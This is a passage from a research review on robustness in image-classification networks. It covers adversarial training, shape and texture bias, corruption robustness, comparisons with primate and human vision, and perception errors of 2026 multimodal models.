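| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| Photographs under attack | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| Shuffled patches | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Common corruptions, such as noise and blur | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The adversarially trained network did better when texture was missing and worse when shape was broken up, which fits a real shift towards shape. But it also did worse on corrupted pictures. GoogLeNet's accuracy on these fell from 58% to 39%, while AlexNet's rose from 35% to 45%. All three networks had become strongly shape-biased, so shape bias can't explain why corruption affected them so differently. Their shape bias also doesn't show that they recognise whole outlines, because adversarial training hardly helped networks with visual anagrams.

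Early filters seem to matter for errors caused by noise. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, first-layer filters were visibly smoother and often lacked colour. When Chen and colleagues added noise to pictures, this network's first feature maps stayed about as smooth as before, while the standard AlexNet let the noise through. They measured filter roughness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. With adversarial training, the average across all convolutional layers fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. It rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20, although that network became the most robust of the three to attacks. Robustness therefore does not require smoother filters throughout the network.

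The masking experiments show that adversarial training widens the range of frequencies a network uses, although smooth filters might suggest the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of the attacks during training. Stronger attacks steadily widened the networks' bands and made them more resistant to perturbations but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variance in robustness. The more robust networks had wider bands, so a network evidently does not need a narrow, human-like band to resist attacks. Adversarial training protected these networks against computed perturbations but left them vulnerable to noise over a wider range of frequencies.

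Smooth filters are compatible with a wide band because a network could block the finest noise in its first layer and still depend on details at many other frequencies.

### A closer match to monkey vision

Adversarial training also makes some units more like cells in the visual cortex. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) showed networks small striped patches and recorded which stripe frequency each unit responded to most strongly. They compared the distribution of these preferences with that of cells in macaque V1, the first stage of the visual cortex. ResNet-50's similarity score was 0.763 after standard training and 0.817 after adversarial training. ResNet-18's scores were 0.771 and 0.790. The standard deviations were between 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference for ResNet-18 is too small to mean much. Even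 after adversarial training, many units preferred the highest frequency tested, which few V1 cells do.

Kong and colleagues also measured how much of a layer's activity goes into fine distinctions. They broke the activity down into independent patterns and ranked these by how much they varied across photographs. The variance of the $n$th pattern falls roughly as

$$v_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

The hundredth pattern has a hundredth of the variance of the first if $\alpha$ is 1 and a tenth if $\alpha$ is 0.5, so with a lower $\alpha$, more of the activity encodes minor differences between pictures. According to a theory based on recordings from mice, a value below 1 means tiny changes in a picture can cause very large changes in the response. The value for macaque V1 was about 1. Robust networks were slightly closer to that value than standard ones but still well below it.

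These findings support a link between robustness and less emphasis on fine detail, but they don't show that reducing that emphasis would make a network robust. Shao's steering experiment tested this more directly, and training towards low frequencies improved robustness only modestly.

### Shape bias and corrupted pictures

Stylized training raised both shape bias and resistance to some corruptions, which led many researchers to think that shape bias caused the resistance. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two by training ResNet-18 networks on different mixtures of photographs, edge maps and painted styles. An edge map is a white-on-black drawing of a picture's contours, so it keeps shape and removes texture. After this first stage, every network except the standard one also trained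 on ordinary photographs, and all of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures from 20 classes.

| Special training pictures | Shape answers on 100 conflict images | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
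| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most robust network was trained on stylized edges blended with photographs, and it gave fewer shape answers than any other specially trained network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make a network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings, so the training pictures don't need to look strange.

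The network trained on edge maps had the first-layer filters that most resembled classic oriented edge filters, but it also had the lowest accuracy on corrupted pictures. This fits poorly with an explanation based on early layers.

In another experiment, the researchers froze all the filters of the standard network and adjusted only the two numbers that rescale and shift each feature map. They did this separately for each corruption, using corrupted pictures. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on blurred pictures and from 61% to 83% on one type of noise. Making the same adjustment with stylized pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The frozen filters must already have produced useful features that the network weighted too little. This shows that many of these errors don't come from missing filters, although the adjustment isn't a practical defence because it requires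 knowing the corruption in advance.

There is evidence that shape bias helps. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) found that networks with more shape bias also did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. But their training methods differed too, so style variety could again have caused both the higher shape bias and the better performance. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise treats it as only a hypothesis that shape bias makes networks robust.

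Coarse information doesn't consistently protect networks either. Across the 48 ResNet-50 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared, greater use of low frequencies went with resistance to attacks but not with better results on corrupted pictures. When they left out the adversarially trained networks, low-frequency use was moderately linked to results on corrupted pictures. Among the adversarially trained networks, the best resistance to attacks came at a shape bias of about 50%, and more shape bias went with less resistance. Some ability to recognise pictures from high frequencies alone went with better results on everything except attacks, although the best network recognised only 9% of such pictures.

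### Results from the developmental diet

Training that imitates a child's visual development raised shape bias and robustness together. Lu and colleagues tested their balanced network, DVD-B, on 16 types of image corruption. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor. Its accuracy also fell with increasing blur roughly as people's does.

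The table shows accuracy under the strongest version of three attacks that use the network's own weights.

| Attack | Standard | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|
| One step, same size for every pixel | 17% | 40% |
| One step, size varies between pixels | 13% | 32% |
| Many small steps | 11% | 39% |

These attacks were probably fairly mild, since the standard network kept at least 11% of its accuracy, whereas Chen's attack left a standard ResNet-50 with 0.4%. The figures therefore can't be compared with those for adversarial training above. In a direct comparison, adversarially trained networks did well against attacks like those in their training, but DVD-B did better under random noise and many natural corruptions. It was about twice as accurate under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train.

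The contrast filter accounted for most of the improvement in robustness, as it did for shape bias. Blur and colour changes alone helped with some kinds of blur and with image compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather. These results don't establish that shape bias made the network robust. The contrast filter changes which features are reliable during training, so it could improve robustness and shape bias separately, as varied styles seem to do in Mummadi's experiment.

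### Whether people can read adversarial images

People can guess networks' answers to adversarial images at rates better than chance, even though adversarial errors are often taken as proof that networks see nothing like people do. Most of the experiments in Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) used "fooling" images, synthetic patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random one for each of 48 such images, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance. People also did better than chance with altered digits and with photographs that had a small adversarial patch in one corner.

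A large share of people can beat chance even if each of them rarely agrees with the network. In the test with 48 labels, guessing would produce one match on average. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that the original analysis counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with one. Someone guessing at random has a 36% chance of no matches, $(47/48)^{48}$, and a 37% chance of exactly one. That leaves a 26% chance of two or more. Adding half of the 37% gives 45%, so the analysis would count nearly half of random guessers as agreeing with the network.

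The average agreement was only about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. Much of it came from a few images that looked like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence. For other images, people seemed to make educated guesses from colour or curvature. One image contained a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano. People had less reason to choose "volcano" when Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, because those objects could also contain such a curve. Across ten images with similarly close alternatives, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

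People can evidently see some of the features that influence a network, but for them those features suggest many objects rather than one. This resembles the difference between recognising a local part and recognising a whole object, though these experiments didn't test spatial frequency or texture separately. Small perturbations of photographs may also affect human perception, an effect reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

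### Visual errors in the models of late 2026

Current multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, rarely fail at simple tasks but still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Across all 18, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a role in 16% of the failed combinations of model and question.

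More reasoning did little to correct these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks but by only 3 on vision. People were most accurate on the visual questions in the candidate set, while models were least accurate on the visual questions in the final test. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures describe the test rather than everyday use.

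*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models. Perception accounted for 53% of them, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), models read the local detail of some zigzag stripes but missed the animal hidden in them, which looks more like the old problem with global shape. In another, a model corrected a misspelled word instead of reporting what was written. These are individual cases, and the researchers don't claim to know how common they are.

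Current models don't seem to share one large blind spot. *HumanVQA* (2026) identified 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of these correctly, and only two were missed by nine or more of the models. The models also don't reproduce typical human errors. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that they can estimate how often visual illusions fool people but are rarely fooled themselves.

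Kelly and colleagues do not attribute the errors in their test to texture. They had a language model label the causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. But the labels describe what went wrong in the answer, such as a wrong count, and not which visual cue produced it. A model that miscounts overlapping keys might have relied on their metallic surface, failed to separate their outlines, or made a mistake in the counting itself. Researchers could begin to distinguish these causes by changing the keys' surface, or removing a band of spatial frequencies from the image, and checking whether the count changes.
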